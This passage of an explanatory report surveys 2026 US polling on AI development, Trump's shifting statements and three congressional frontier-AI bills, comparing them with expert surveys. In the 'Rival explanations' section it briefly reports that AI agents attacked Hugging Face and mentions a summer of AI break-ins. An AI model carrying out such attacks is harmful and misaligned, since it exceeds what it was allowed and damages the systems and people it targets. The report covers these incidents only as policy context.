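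| Question | Pollster and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead? | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
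| Pause immediately until safety is proven? | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Just under two-thirds in favour |

The questions in the table are condensed. Another poll found public support for specific duties as well. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June, and 89 per cent supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for "their most powerful AI systems". The same share supported independent review before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

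"Slow down" is the answer closest to what Amodei called pacing, but the polls don't show support for his plan or anyone else's, because a person who would accept a two-month delay and a person who wants a ten-year one can both choose it. The answer also doesn't show whether they think America should slow down if China refuses. Many people who wanted regulation were suspicious of the companies' proposals for it. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 per cent of respondents thought they were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

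In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, more respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent) than of AI causing human extinction (33 per cent). A third is a large share for such an extreme outcome, but the pollster attached no number to "high risk", so some respondents may have meant a 5 per cent chance and others 50.

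### Trump after the "hoax" post

Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a hoax, but his tone changed within weeks. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. He met technology leaders at the White House that autumn and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

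According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements are compatible if Trump thinks that AI has some real dangers, that his officials and the companies can handle them, and that binding rules would help China. They are hard to reconcile with his September post, and he did not explain why his position changed. Election pressure is one possible reason, since only 31 per cent of Labow's respondents approved of his handling of AI. Private briefings and the summer's cyberattacks are others, and the order of events doesn't show which of these influenced him.

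### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan; the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff; and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican supporter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares them. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could stop a dangerous model, but none is law.

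| Duty or power | Proposal | Closest result from the expert surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of advanced models | All three | 98% of GovAI's respondents supported tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Government can block a dangerous model | All three | 51–78% of Uuk and colleagues' respondents thought that limits set by a third party, with an immediate halt, would be effective |
| Government approval before release | MONITOR Act | Merely notifying the government before release ranked 46th of GovAI's 50 practices |
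| Government evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI Act draft | 98% of GovAI's respondents supported outside audits, though not necessarily by the state |
| Liability for a model's unintended acts against third parties | SAFE AI Act draft | No survey result, but Arnold and Toner listed clear liability as common ground |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act draft | In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress and 39% faster |

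Evaluation, which all three proposals contain, matches expert opinion most closely, followed by audits. Experts have been much less enthusiastic about licensing, and no survey shows that most of them support a speed limit. The public seems more willing than the experts to give the government power over releases. That may be because Verasight's question stipulated that the system had been "found to pose a risk", which is the hardest thing for a regulator to establish.

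Trahan's revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act draft is the most ambitious of the proposals, but most of its measures would begin only after 18 months, a long delay given how often forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

The three proposals would add federal powers without overriding stronger state laws. By contrast, Congress spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to override state rules without putting much in their place. Leading the Future had spent over $50 million seeking a single national framework, and preemption could still return in a later bill or in exchange for Republican votes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Trump could also veto whatever passed.

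### Rival explanations

Most of the public's wariness came before the events of September 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 69 per cent of respondents said in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 74 per cent said so in March 2026. Both results came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and Coxon resigned that September. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

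The summer's incidents may have added to public concern about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but sampling error alone could produce a change that small. Hacking topped the list of risks in October, as one would expect after a summer of AI break-ins, but there is no earlier poll using the same list to show whether it already did. The incidents had a clearer effect on some company leaders, since Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down.

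Concern about jobs fits the timing better. Semafor reports a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought the government should give high priority to protecting workers, the same share as for keeping AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota told the newspaper that his main concern was losing his job, but he also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Many people probably hold both fears without clearly ranking them. Concern about jobs is a good explanation for the demand for regulation, but the polls show only that both attitudes are common, not that one causes the other.

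Competition with China seems to have influenced politicians more than voters. Just under half of AP-NORC respondents called it a highly important goal for AI policy. But Trump has cited it in nearly every statement against strict rules, from the executive order to his remark about guardrails. It may be his real reason, or a respectable justification for a policy that the industry's donors also want.

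Lobbying money could have its largest effect in preventing laws, where its influence is hardest to see. A new law has to get through the House, the Senate and the White House, so a donor who opposes it has to win in only one of them. If a legislator quietly drops a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was, no vote records it. Congress passed no major law on frontier AI in 2025 or 2026. Leading the Future's critics would expect that if its money worked, but it would also be expected without the money, because Congress passes few major laws on any subject.

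There is little sign that the "doomer" label changed what voters wanted. The AP-NORC poll began ten days after Trump's "hoax" post, and a majority of Republicans, the people most likely to believe him, still thought AI was moving too fast. The label could have had an effect too small to see in this result. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The gap may be fairly new, since Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest.

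Republicans may have taken their cue from Trump's attacks on AI critics, or Democrats may have come to distrust an industry they associate with him. Pollsters could test the effect of labels by questioning the same people before and after they hear the warnings called a hoax or a doomer plot. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gap between the parties those labels caused.

The label was better received among politicians. Sacks used it while he advised the president, and the administration tried to stop state regulation throughout that period. But he and Trump had other reasons to oppose state laws, including concerns about China, cost and the interests of their allies in the industry, and they would probably have opposed the laws even without the label.
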